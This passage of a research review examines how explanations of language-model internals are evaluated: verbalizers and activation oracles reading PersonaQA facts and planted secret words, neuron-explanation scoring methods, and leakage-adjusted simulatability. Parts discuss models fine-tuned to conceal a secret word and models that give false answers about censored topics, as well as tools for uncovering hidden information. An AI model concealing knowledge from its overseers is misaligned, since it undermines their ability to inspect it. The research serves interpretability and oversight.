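Li and colleagues also examined LIT's wrong answers. When LIT was given activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answer was the country that fits the person's name 94% of the time and the country the target had learned 3% of the time. The stereotypical country was a less frequent answer (72%) for the target that had learned the stereotypes.

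Patchscopes seemed to do better on two of the shuffled attributes, scoring 24% on sports and 27% on board games. But there are few common sports and board games, and it had 32 attempts at each question. An ordinary Llama model scored 19% on both with 32 attempts and no activations.

A verbalizer can also be trained on facts that its target never learned. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on a larger set of fantasy people, then had it read one target that had learned the facts and one that had not. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT's accuracy was 24% with the first target and 27% with the second, and Patchscopes' was 35% and 37%. Both methods were at least as accurate when the target lacked the facts, so the correct answers did not come from the target. Some were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values in this set.

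Li and colleagues conclude that a verbalizer may have to learn the same facts as the model it reads. That would seriously limit its use for discovering anything new, and teaching it those facts may not work. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that oracles fine-tuned on a concept became unable to name it. The original oracle could still name the concept, and a linear probe could still find it inside the fine-tuned oracle. The fine-tuned oracle was usually confident in its wrong answers.

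The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The target had learned the facts, since it completed sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" with the right country 86% of the time. But it didn't need the person's country to process "My name is Gravos Brixuna", so the activations may not have contained that fact. In the larger fantasy set, a linear probe averaged only about 25%. The verbalizer would also have had to spell "Veloria", a name it had never been trained on. The shuffled version avoids the spelling problem, because every verbalizer can already produce the word "France". And while a missing fact would explain why LIT didn't output "France", it wouldn't explain why LIT output "Pakistan" 94% of the time.

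### Hidden facts that verbalizers do recover

There is also good evidence that verbalizers can read what a model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues built their own shuffled version of PersonaQA, with 100 people, and used it to test activation oracles, which are trained on about a million examples from several kinds of task. On open-source models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained oracle to about 14% for a fully trained one. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, but the amount of training made no clear difference.

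Those numbers are low, but it is unclear how high they could have been. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but were near chance when the same facts appeared as yes-or-no questions, so they may not have stored the facts robustly. It is also unclear how much of the rise from 5% to 14% came from reading the target, because an untrained oracle may fail by not answering in the right form. A trained oracle given another person's activations would be a better comparison.

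The results on secret words are more convincing. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to hint at a different word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the fine-tuning data nor the prompts, and the oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best existing method that uses the model's internals. Always guessing the same one of the 20 words would have been right 5% of the time.

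Even this success may not count as privileged information in the strict sense, which excludes anything a researcher can get by prompting. The oracle matched or beat the best prompting method on only two of the three kinds of secret in the study. In that method, the researchers started a message with words such as "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

NLAs provide the cleanest evidence. The secret-word rates of 14% to 27% in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* included positions inside the model's own hints. The paper also gave rates for only the user's message and the surrounding formatting, where the text was identical for the moon, ship and snow copies of each base model. The explanations still named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of these positions, and either of the other two words at no more than 2.8%. At one token of the question "What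 is the secret word in this text?", one copy's explanation mentioned a celestial body, another's a ship, and the third's snow and ice. All three copies also used the same verbalizer, so its prior cannot explain the difference.

Verbalizers may find secret words but not the countries in PersonaQA because a model trained to hint at "moon" draws on the word in every conversation, whereas a model draws on Mohammad Aziz's country only when someone asks about it. The secrets may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations, and that simple tools can identify the subject from these biases. To reduce this effect, Karvonen and colleagues used secret-word models whose fine-tuning data was 90% ordinary chat. Still, success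 with planted secrets may overstate how well verbalizers would find something a model had picked up in ordinary training.

### The text-inversion critique

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) argues that many apparent successes of activation oracles come from *text inversion*, in which the oracle recovers the words near the activation and paraphrases them. Training encourages this, because in about 600,000 of the million training examples the oracle is trained to predict the text before or after an activation. If a model has just written about modular arithmetic and the oracle describes the model as uncertain about modular arithmetic, the oracle may only have recovered the words.

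The accompanying post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes a test that keeps the nearby words fixed. A model worked on maths problems in two forms, one complete and one with a necessary fact missing, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The test used 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in the model's reasoning about either form. The oracle received the activations for a fragment and had to determine whether the problem was missing information. It gave the same answer for both forms in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing. It also reported missing information in 59% of cases where the problem was complete.

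PersonaQA changes the target's weights and this test changes the earlier context, but in both the words are identical, so any difference in the answers would have to come from the model's state. The result counts as a miss by the oracle only if the activations for those few words contained the difference, and checking that would require a probe.

Other tests gave similar results. When the oracle predicted the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, its guesses included "10" and "12" for every problem, even when the true answer was 138 or −8,369. When it explained why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, about 10% of its answers were correct and specific. About half of those remained after the researchers removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. They then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 examples so that the model would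 change course at the same words but for a different reason. Every time the oracle correctly updated its explanation, it repeated a keyword from just before those words.

The oracle's own knowledge caused a separate problem. Qwen models know about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, but they give false answers about them or refuse to discuss them. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, and it revealed the censored information more readily without activations than with them. Its training had apparently weakened the censorship, so when it reveals such facts, it may not be reading them from the model's activations. Jakkli and colleagues recommend that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations, which is the null condition of a likelihood gap applied to whole answers.

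The oracles did pass one demanding test. The researchers added so little of a "pirate" vector to a model's activations that its text hardly changed. A language model that read the text did not detect the change, but the oracle did. Oracles can therefore report something that isn't in the text, at least when it is a simple concept that someone has added. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the oracles with more realistic training conversations and questions designed so that text inversion would not help. The oracles became easier to use, but their capabilities improved only marginally.

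### How a question supplies the answer

The question "Is the model hiding information about organ harvesting?" already gives an oracle the subject. Even a neutral question implies that an answer exists and indicates what kind of answer it should be. If the question is "What is the patient's name?", a verbalizer that has learned to always answer will give a name whether or not it can read one from the activation.

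*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes. A Llama model read each summary, and three verbalizers answered questions about its final activation. The verbalizers were an activation oracle, a LatentQA model of the same kind as LIT, and the model from *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which can also read activations from other models. They got the patient's name right at most 9% of the time and gave a wrong one 87% to 99% of the time. When asked what medication, symptom or history the summary mentioned besides the main complaint, all three answered warfarin, a blood thinner, for a 17-year-old with chest pain and no recorded medication.

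The rate of invented names is somewhat inflated because the scoring also counts initials and placeholders. In two of the three published examples, the activation oracle answered "NAME_1", which is a placeholder for a removed name. The warfarin answers are clearer cases of confabulation.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to make the verbalizer write down what it can read before anyone asks a question. Their method, AVPO, works as follows:

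1. An inverter receives the activation of the last token and learns to reproduce the text that the target read. It never sees a question.
2. For each training activation, the inverter writes eight versions. A second model answers one question about the gist and one about a detail from each version, and a judge compares the answers with the source text.
3. The inverter trains to prefer the best version over the worst. The researchers repeat this for several rounds.
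4. At test time, the second model answers questions from the inverter's text alone, without the activation or the source.

The reward in step 2 is

R = 0.35 × gist + 0.35 × detail + 0.30 × anchor

where "anchor" measures how well the names and numbers in the reconstruction match those in the source. An invented name lowers this part of the score, so the inverter has a reason to leave out what it cannot read.

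On 1,560 short texts, with Llama's activations and a small Qwen model as the inverter, AVPO's average score for gist and detail rose from 0.39 before preference training to 0.62 after. The best verbalizer that sees the question scored 0.49. On the patient summaries, AVPO gave a wrong name only 10% of the time and the right name just 3% of the time, so the improvement came from saying less.

These scores favour AVPO to some extent, because the same Qwen model that provided the rewards in training also answered and graded the main test. That model also had instructions always to commit to its best guess, so prior knowledge could still enter when it answered from the reconstruction. Zhao and colleagues estimated the effect in their case studies by asking questions with no text at all:

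| Question | No text | Verbalizers that see the question | AVPO before preference training | AVPO after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's age, within two years | 20% | 32–39% | 49% | 27% |
| Patient's sex | 70% | 99–100% | 96% | 70% |
| What a harmful request asks for | 7% | 54–66% | 64% | 77% |
| Its category, from a list of ten | 26% | 57–63% | 77% | 78% |

The last two rows are average grades from a judge that gives partial credit. Without any text, listing the ten categories in the question raised the grade to 26%, from 7% for the open question about the same requests. The final version of AVPO got the patient's sex right no more often than a model with nothing to read, although the verbalizers given the question were almost always right. Preference training apparently led the inverter to drop that information because its rewards rarely depended on it.

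Writing the text first doesn't stop the inverter from inventing details. One summary described a 67-year-old woman who had trouble sleeping after her son's death. Before preference training, the inverter wrote that she had a two-year history of difficulty swallowing. But the error is visible in the text before anyone asks a question, so a researcher who gets a wrong answer can check whether the inverter or the answering model introduced it.

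AVPO also has the same problem as text inversion, because it trains the model to invert text. The judge compares every answer with the source text, so no answer could score higher than an exact copy. For Mohammad Aziz, a perfect reconstruction would be "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and a model answering from it would still have to guess his country. When Li and colleagues answered PersonaQA questions from reconstructed text, they got 36% of countries right in the original version, 2% in the shuffled version and none in the fantasy version.

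A verbalizer can report information held in the target without being given the question. Like AVPO's inverter, an NLA receives no question, yet NLAs named secret words that appeared nowhere in the prompt. NLAs can do this because their explanations have to help a second model rebuild the activation, which can contain information the target has added. AVPO's inverter learns to reproduce the text, which contains no such information.

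## Predicting a neuron's activity from its explanation

Claims about a neuron are easier to check than claims about what a model knows or suspects. Anyone with the model can run it on new text and record how active the neuron is at each token, so an explanation of the neuron makes predictions that can turn out wrong. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, built a test on this idea that most later work follows or reacts against. They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model:

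1. They ran GPT-2 XL on a large collection of text and found the excerpts that activated the neuron most.
2. GPT-4 read those excerpts, with the neuron's activation at each token, and wrote a short explanation.
3. GPT-4 then acted as a reader, which the paper calls a simulator. It received the explanation and other excerpts without activations, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token.
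4. The *simulation score* was the correlation between the predictions and the true activations.

If aᵢ is the true activation at token i and sᵢ is the predicted one, the correlation is

r = average of (aᵢ − mean of a)(sᵢ − mean of s) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of s)

The correlation score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly with the true activations and 0 when the two are unrelated. It is still 1 if every prediction is half the true activation.

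The reader takes the explanation at its plain meaning, so the 32 descriptions that were moved to the wrong units and kept their full likelihood gap would score close to zero here.

OpenAI's summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the vast majority of explanations scored badly, though over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

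In their class notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe two useful comparisons. The first is a table of the neuron's average activation for each token, which predicts activity while ignoring context. If the table predicts as well as the explanation, the explanation adds nothing beyond a list of words. The second is a search for directions in activation space that are easier to explain than single neurons. Neurons in layer 10 scored 0.147 on average, while the directions scored 0.718. The search alternated between writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit the explanation's predictions, so part of the improvement came from changing the object to suit the explanation.

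Bills and colleagues also had a stricter score. They replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how far its next-token probabilities moved:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron fixed at its mean)

A score of 1 means the model behaves the same with the predicted activity as with the neuron's real activity, and 0 means the prediction works no better than the neuron's average activity. This test took too much compute to run widely, so most of the published scores are correlations.

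### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation needs a prediction for every token, which is hard to scale to sparse autoencoders with millions of features. Each feature is also inactive on nearly all text, so the main difficulty is predicting where it is active at all. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) therefore ask the reader yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, the reader gets the explanation and five short passages, and decides which passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, each passage has some tokens marked, and the reader decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

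Scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600, or $18,700 if the model's provider does not reveal the probabilities of tokens in the prompt.

Paulo and colleagues tested each explanation on 100 passages that activated the feature, spread evenly over its range of activation strengths, and 100 that did not. The median accuracy was 76% on fuzzing and 74% on detection. With explanations assigned at random, both medians were 51%, so the scores depend on which feature an explanation describes. An autoencoder with random weights reached only 55% and 54%, so the scores also depend on the autoencoder being trained.

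Fuzzing and detection scores can differ sharply for the same explanation. One explanation described verbs that connect a subject to further details, often in formal or descriptive writing. The feature was active on "is" in sentences like "This is needed because Magento". Fuzzing accuracy was 90%, because the reader could see that a marked "is" was a linking verb. But linking verbs are so common that the reader could not tell which passages activated the feature, and detection accuracy was 43%. Another explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because simulation also requires the reader to say which part of the address activates the feature.

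Across 800 explanations, fuzzing scores agreed best with simulation scores, with a rank correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings (0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection).

### How the choice of text changes the score

EleutherAI, the research group behind detection and fuzzing, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation of this feature can be too broad ("the word 'stop'") or too narrow ("'stop' after 'don't'"). *Recall* is the share of activating passages that the explanation covers, and *precision* is the share of covered passages that activate the feature.

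Suppose that 100 of 10,000 passages activate the feature and that another 400 contain "stop" in other contexts. The broad explanation then divides the passages like this:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "stop" | 100 | 400 |
| Does not contain "stop" | 0 | 9,500 |

Its recall is 100% (100/100) and its precision is 20% (100/500). The table below compares the three possible explanations if 60 of the activating passages contain "don't" and 40 contain "won't". The last column gives the expected accuracy on 100 activating passages and 100 random inactive ones, the mixture that Paulo and colleagues used.

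| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Correlation, all 10,000 passages | Accuracy, 100 active and 100 inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| "Stop" | 100% | 20% | 0.44 | 98% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 60% | 100% | 0.77 | 80% |

Over the whole collection, the narrow explanation predicts the feature much better than the broad one. The balanced test ranks the broad one higher because only about four of the 100 random inactive passages contain "stop".

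A test that uses only activating passages is worse because it measures only recall. The broad explanation scores 100%, and so does "this unit responds to text", which had a likelihood gap of zero. Many human studies use this kind of test, showing people the images that most activate a neuron and asking whether the description fits.

Bills and colleagues mixed top-activating excerpts with random ones, usually five of each. In the example, there is an 82% chance that none of five random excerpts is a false positive, in which case "stop" looks as good as the correct explanation. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, make the same argument about a neuron that responds only to "2000" and an explanation that says "2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is false, but a random excerpt almost never contains "2001", so the error rarely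 lowers the score.

Oversampling the activating passages is reasonable, since a purely random sample would contain almost none. The error comes from treating the sample as the whole collection. In the example, each of the 100 inactive passages represents 99 in the collection, while each activating passage represents only itself. Counting each of the four false positives 99 times gives 396, close to the true 400, and precision is again 20%. The estimate is noisy, though, and would be 34% if the sample contained two false positives instead of four.

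In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used human labels and this kind of correction, called importance sampling, to estimate correlation over a whole set of images. An image model first guessed which images would matter most, people labelled mainly those, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this selection. Together with a better way of combining several people's answers, this cut the cost of their study from about $108,000 to $720.

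A purely random test can also score an explanation too high. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which make up about one token in 10,000. A random sample may contain neither. Then, if the reader always answers "inactive", any explanation gets perfect accuracy, even one that leaves out Los Angeles.

In their own test, the reader sees three passages, with low, medium and high activation, and has to put them in order. They tried it on 80 synthetic features, comparing the correct explanation with one that reversed high and medium activation. The correct explanation scored higher for all 80 features on their test, for 67 when the reader predicted activation in ten bins, and for at most 22 with yes-or-no scoring. The comparison favours a ranking test, since the false explanations were wrong only about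 strength, but it does show how much information about strength a yes-or-no score discards.

The choice of text affects how explanations are written as well as how they are scored. When Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer only the strongest examples for one feature, its explanation described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When they gave it examples of all strengths, the explanation also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and detection accuracy rose from 74% to 93%. For another feature, the wider selection hid the pattern. The explanation based on the strongest examples was about food and leftovers and was 89% accurate, while the one based on the wider selection was a vague sentence about prepositions and possession and was 54% accurate. Testing only on the strongest examples would not have revealed that the buffer explanation was too narrow.

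### Removing and adding labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applies two tests to 18 of the formulas researchers have used to compare an explanation with a neuron's activity. Both tests start with a neuron and a list of which inputs contain the concept that best describes that neuron.

The *Missing Labels Test* removes each positive label with probability one half, as if the explanation were too narrow. The *Extra Labels Test* adds random positive labels until there are about twice as many, as if it were too broad. Either change makes the description worse, so the score should fall. Oikarinen and colleagues count a neuron as a success if the score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they pass a metric if it succeeds on more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests. They used real neurons from vision and language models, and simulated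 neurons that matched their concept perfectly. These are some of the success rates on real neurons:

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
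| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen activating input gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen inactive one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and are covered by the explanation, divided by the number that do at least one of these. Cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve also passed.

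Most of the failures happen because the neurons are rarely active. Accuracy counts the thousands of inputs where the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent, so changing a few labels hardly affects it. In the "stop" example, the broad explanation is 96% accurate over the 10,000 passages, but predicting "never active" is 99% accurate. When Oikarinen and colleagues simulated neurons that were active on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall could detect extra labels, but sparse autoencoder features are usually active far less often than that.

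The two rows for correlation use the same formula on different inputs, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence here that sampling matters as much as the metric. Oikarinen and colleagues found further support in a second experiment, which used neurons whose function they knew, such as the output units of an image classifier. They checked how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 over all inputs but 0.66 on top and random inputs, and recall scored 0.67.

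These tests assume that someone has correctly labelled where an explanation applies. When the reader is a language model, a low score can also mean that the model misinterpreted a good explanation.

### Checking the best explanations

Huang and colleagues looked for false positives by testing 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted the explanation, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large collection of text for places where the neuron was active, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered those places.

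Average precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. An explanation paired with a random neuron got an F1 of zero. The explanation "days of the week" correctly predicted the neuron's activity on "Wednesday", but the neuron was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence and active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score, but those scores were all between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation to correlate with. The audit also treats any activation above zero as active, and some of the missed cases may be weak activations that barely affect a correlation. The precision figure is harder to explain this way, because about a third of the inputs that fitted the explanation did not activate the neuron at all.

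An explanation can also predict when a neuron is active without describing what the neuron does. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might make later layers start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the explanation "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

Huang and colleagues tested the neurons' effects by swapping activations between inputs. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenter runs it on "The year after 2000 is", copies the activation of a neuron that supposedly represents years, and inserts that activation while the model processes the first sentence. If the model uses this neuron to represent the year, the answer should change to 2001.

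Swapping a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour in this way on any task tested. Swapping groups of neurons whose explanations best matched a concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations, worked about as well as swapping neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Choosing neurons by how closely their measured activity followed the relevant words worked much better on every task. The information was therefore in the layer, but the explanations were a poor guide to finding it, so someone who wants to edit a model should not use them to choose neurons. The experiment doesn't refute an explanation that only claims to describe when a neuron is active.

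Some features are easier to explain by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words about reputation, although the text that activates it has no obvious pattern. To score explanations of this kind, they generate text with and without the feature turned up, and measure how much more likely the explanation becomes:

intervention score = average log p(explanation | text with the feature turned up) − average log p(explanation | ordinary text)

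The intervention score is the difference between a likelihood measured under the intervention and the same likelihood measured on the unaltered model. Real explanations scored higher than random ones, and features from a trained autoencoder scored higher than random features. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a low fuzzing score can mean that the explainer looked at what activates the feature when it should have looked at how the feature affects the model's output.

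### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

A random explanation scores about 50% on fuzzing, which shows that the score depends on the feature. It does not show that the feature reflects anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by applying the idea of randomised weights to the whole procedure. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models, an open family of language models, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they used five versions:

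- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the very start of training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token gets a new vector of random noise as its input

From each autoencoder they sampled 100 features, had Llama 3.1 70B explain them, and scored the explanations by fuzzing, measured as AUC.

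For the largest model, the curves for the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped. The control was near chance. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider for the smallest Pythia, and earlier work on single-layer transformers had also found a clear difference. The problem therefore seems to grow with model size, and large models are the ones people most want to explain.

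One interpretation is that the score is insensitive to learned computation. If an untrained network gets the same score as a trained one, the score cannot be evidence that an autoencoder has found what the network learned in training.

The other reading is that the explanations of the random networks are correct. A random network still gives each token its own consistent vector, and the later layers transform it without destroying it. Heap and colleagues show why with a simple case. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few active features z, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives

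Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are active, but in new directions, and an autoencoder can find them again. The control supports this reading. When a token no longer has a consistent vector, the autoencoder has nothing regular to find, and the scores collapse.

Both readings can be true because they concern different questions. Fuzzing measures whether a description predicts where a feature is active, not where the pattern came from, so it is a mistake to treat a high average score as evidence of learned concepts.

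Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and found that trained and randomised models differed. In the randomised models, most features were active on only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some features were active on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. A table of average activations per token, like the one Bills and colleagues used, should predict the single-token features well and these broader ones badly. How much better an explanation predicts activity than such a table does is therefore a better sign of learned structure than the explanation's raw score.

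The published examples also suggest that the scores overstate how accurate the explanations of the random networks are. In the Pythia model at the start of training, one feature was active on the word "trainers". Its strongest examples were about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes, which share only the spelling, but the explanation began "Nouns denoting people who train others". Another feature was active on "papers", including sandpaper, and its explanation described academic and court documents. The network contained no information about what either word means, so the explainer supplied the meaning from its own knowledge. This would barely lower the fuzzing score, because a reader looking for people who train others will still accept a mark on "trainers". A fairer test would use passages in which the word has its other meanings, along with words such as "coaches" that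 fit the explanation but are spelled differently.

### Comparing published scores

Researchers use these scores to argue that one kind of autoencoder is easier to interpret than another, often by comparing results from different papers. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much the scores change for the same features when only the procedure varies. They used autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features in each experiment. They varied the collection of text, the random draw of activating examples, the model writing the explanations, and the explanations' wording.

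Their main measure is the *intraclass correlation*:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

It is 1 if each feature gets the same score under every procedure, and near 0 if a feature's scores differ from one another as much as they differ from other features' scores. Estimates can be slightly negative. Each cell gives the result for Pythia, then for Apertus.

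| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly change when someone rephrases an explanation. Fuzzing scores do change, so they partly measure the wording, which is a problem because fuzzing agreed best with human ratings. A feature's simulation score on one random set of examples doesn't predict its score on another.

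Van der Ben and colleagues also divided the total variance among its causes. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The type of autoencoder accounted for at most 11%, which occurred for detection on Apertus, where the collection of text accounted for 50%. For every score and both models, the choices in the procedure together accounted for more of the variance than the type of autoencoder did.

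Some of these results may not reflect a problem with the scores. The autoencoders may have been about equally interpretable, in which case their share should be small. A feature can also deserve different scores on Wikipedia and on computer code if it responds to different things there. But scores were unstable even between the Pile and C4, two broad collections of mostly web text, where that explanation is weaker.

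Errors from the random draw matter less for an average than for a particular feature, because they mostly cancel when averaged. If a new draw typically moves each feature's score by 0.2, and the movements are independent, the mean of 250 features moves by only about 0.013. A change of text collection can shift all the scores together, and averaging does not remove that shift. Pythia's mean simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections with the same autoencoder. A 0.1 difference between scores from two papers that used different text is therefore no evidence that one autoencoder is better. Scoring both autoencoders with the same text, explainer and reader removes the shared shift, but which one scores higher may still depend on the scoring method. The largest difference that van der Ben and colleagues found between two types of autoencoder was small to medium on simulation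 and almost zero on fuzzing.

The choice of which features to sample can also change the average score. Zhang and Wang found that the quarter of features contributing most to an autoencoder's total activity had slightly less accurate explanations than the rest (61.8% of rankings correct, compared with 64.1%). A plain average weights every feature equally, even though this quarter makes up most of what the autoencoder represents.

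The random draw matters a great deal for individual features. Researchers often pick the highest-scoring features to study or to steer a model with. For simulation and detection, the top-ten lists from two random draws overlapped about as little as two unrelated lists would, which is 0.4 features on average when choosing from 250. The explanations stayed similar in meaning across draws, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. Relying on a single feature's score therefore requires testing it on several fresh sets of examples.

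## Predicting a model's decisions from its explanations

Researchers can test an explanation of a decision much as they test an explanation of a neuron, by checking whether it helps a reader predict what the model does. Suppose a model approves or rejects loan applications, and a reader who sees only the applications predicts 70% of its decisions correctly. If the reader gets 85% right after also reading the model's explanations, the explanations are worth 15 percentage points. This difference is called *simulatability*. If x is the input, e the explanation and ŷ the model's decision,

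simulatability = accuracy at predicting ŷ from x and e − accuracy at predicting ŷ from x alone

This is close to usable information, with accuracy in place of bits. The target is the model's own decision, even when it is wrong.

Subtracting the second accuracy removes whatever the reader could have worked out from the application, but explanations can still score highly by revealing the decision, a problem called *leakage*. If every explanation of a rejection reads "This applicant should be turned down", the reader gets every decision right. Simulatability is then 30 points, the most this reader could gain, although the explanations contain no reasons.

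Discarding explanations that leak the answer would discard most good ones too, because people naturally mention a conclusion when they explain it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that a reader could get the answer from the explanation alone for about 85% of human explanations in CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, and about 97% in e-SNLI, the set of sentence pairs that Perez and colleagues used.

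### Three corrections for leakage

Three well-known corrections from 2020 to 2024 mostly used readers from the T5 family, which are far weaker than current models. These corrections are now mainly of historical interest, but the problems they were meant to solve still affect newer tests.

The first is the *leakage-adjusted simulatability* of Hase and colleagues, or LAS. It works as follows:

1. Train a reader to predict the model's answers from the input and the explanation, randomly hiding one or the other during training so that the reader can also work with just one.
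2. Give the reader each explanation without its input. If the reader still predicts the answer, count the explanation as leaking.
3. Compute simulatability separately for the leaking and non-leaking explanations.
4. Average the two results with equal weight:

LAS = ½ (simulatability of leaking explanations + simulatability of non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 loan explanations leak. The explanations raise the reader's accuracy from 70% to 100% on those 90 cases and lower it from 60% to 50% on the other ten. Plain simulatability is 26 points because most of the cases leak, while LAS weights the two groups equally and is (30 − 10)/2 = 10 points.

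The adjustment changed which explanations looked best. On the common-sense questions, Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those of several models:

| Source of the explanations | Reader's accuracy with input and explanation | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| A system that writes an explanation for every option, then uses them to choose | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| A single model that answers and then justifies its answer | 92.3% | −1.3 |

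The single model's explanations gave the reader the highest accuracy but the lowest LAS of the three. Hase and colleagues also collected human ratings of explanation quality, which did not follow LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the reader could get the answer from the explanation alone, so judging explanations by these ratings would have favoured ones that leak the answer.

LAS limits the influence of leaking explanations but doesn't remove the benefit of leaking. In the loan example, the bare sentence "This applicant should be turned down" still gets 30 points within the leaking group. The equal weighting also gives a few unusual cases a lot of influence. If 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half the score.

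Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, took a different approach and asked what an explanation adds to a statement of the answer. For each question they built a *vacuous rationale*, b, by combining the question and answer into one sentence. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then trained one reader to recover the answer y from the vacuous rationale, and another to recover it from the vacuous rationale together with the real one, r:

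REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

If the answer's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, REV is 0.68 bits. An explanation that only repeats the vacuous sentence scores about zero.

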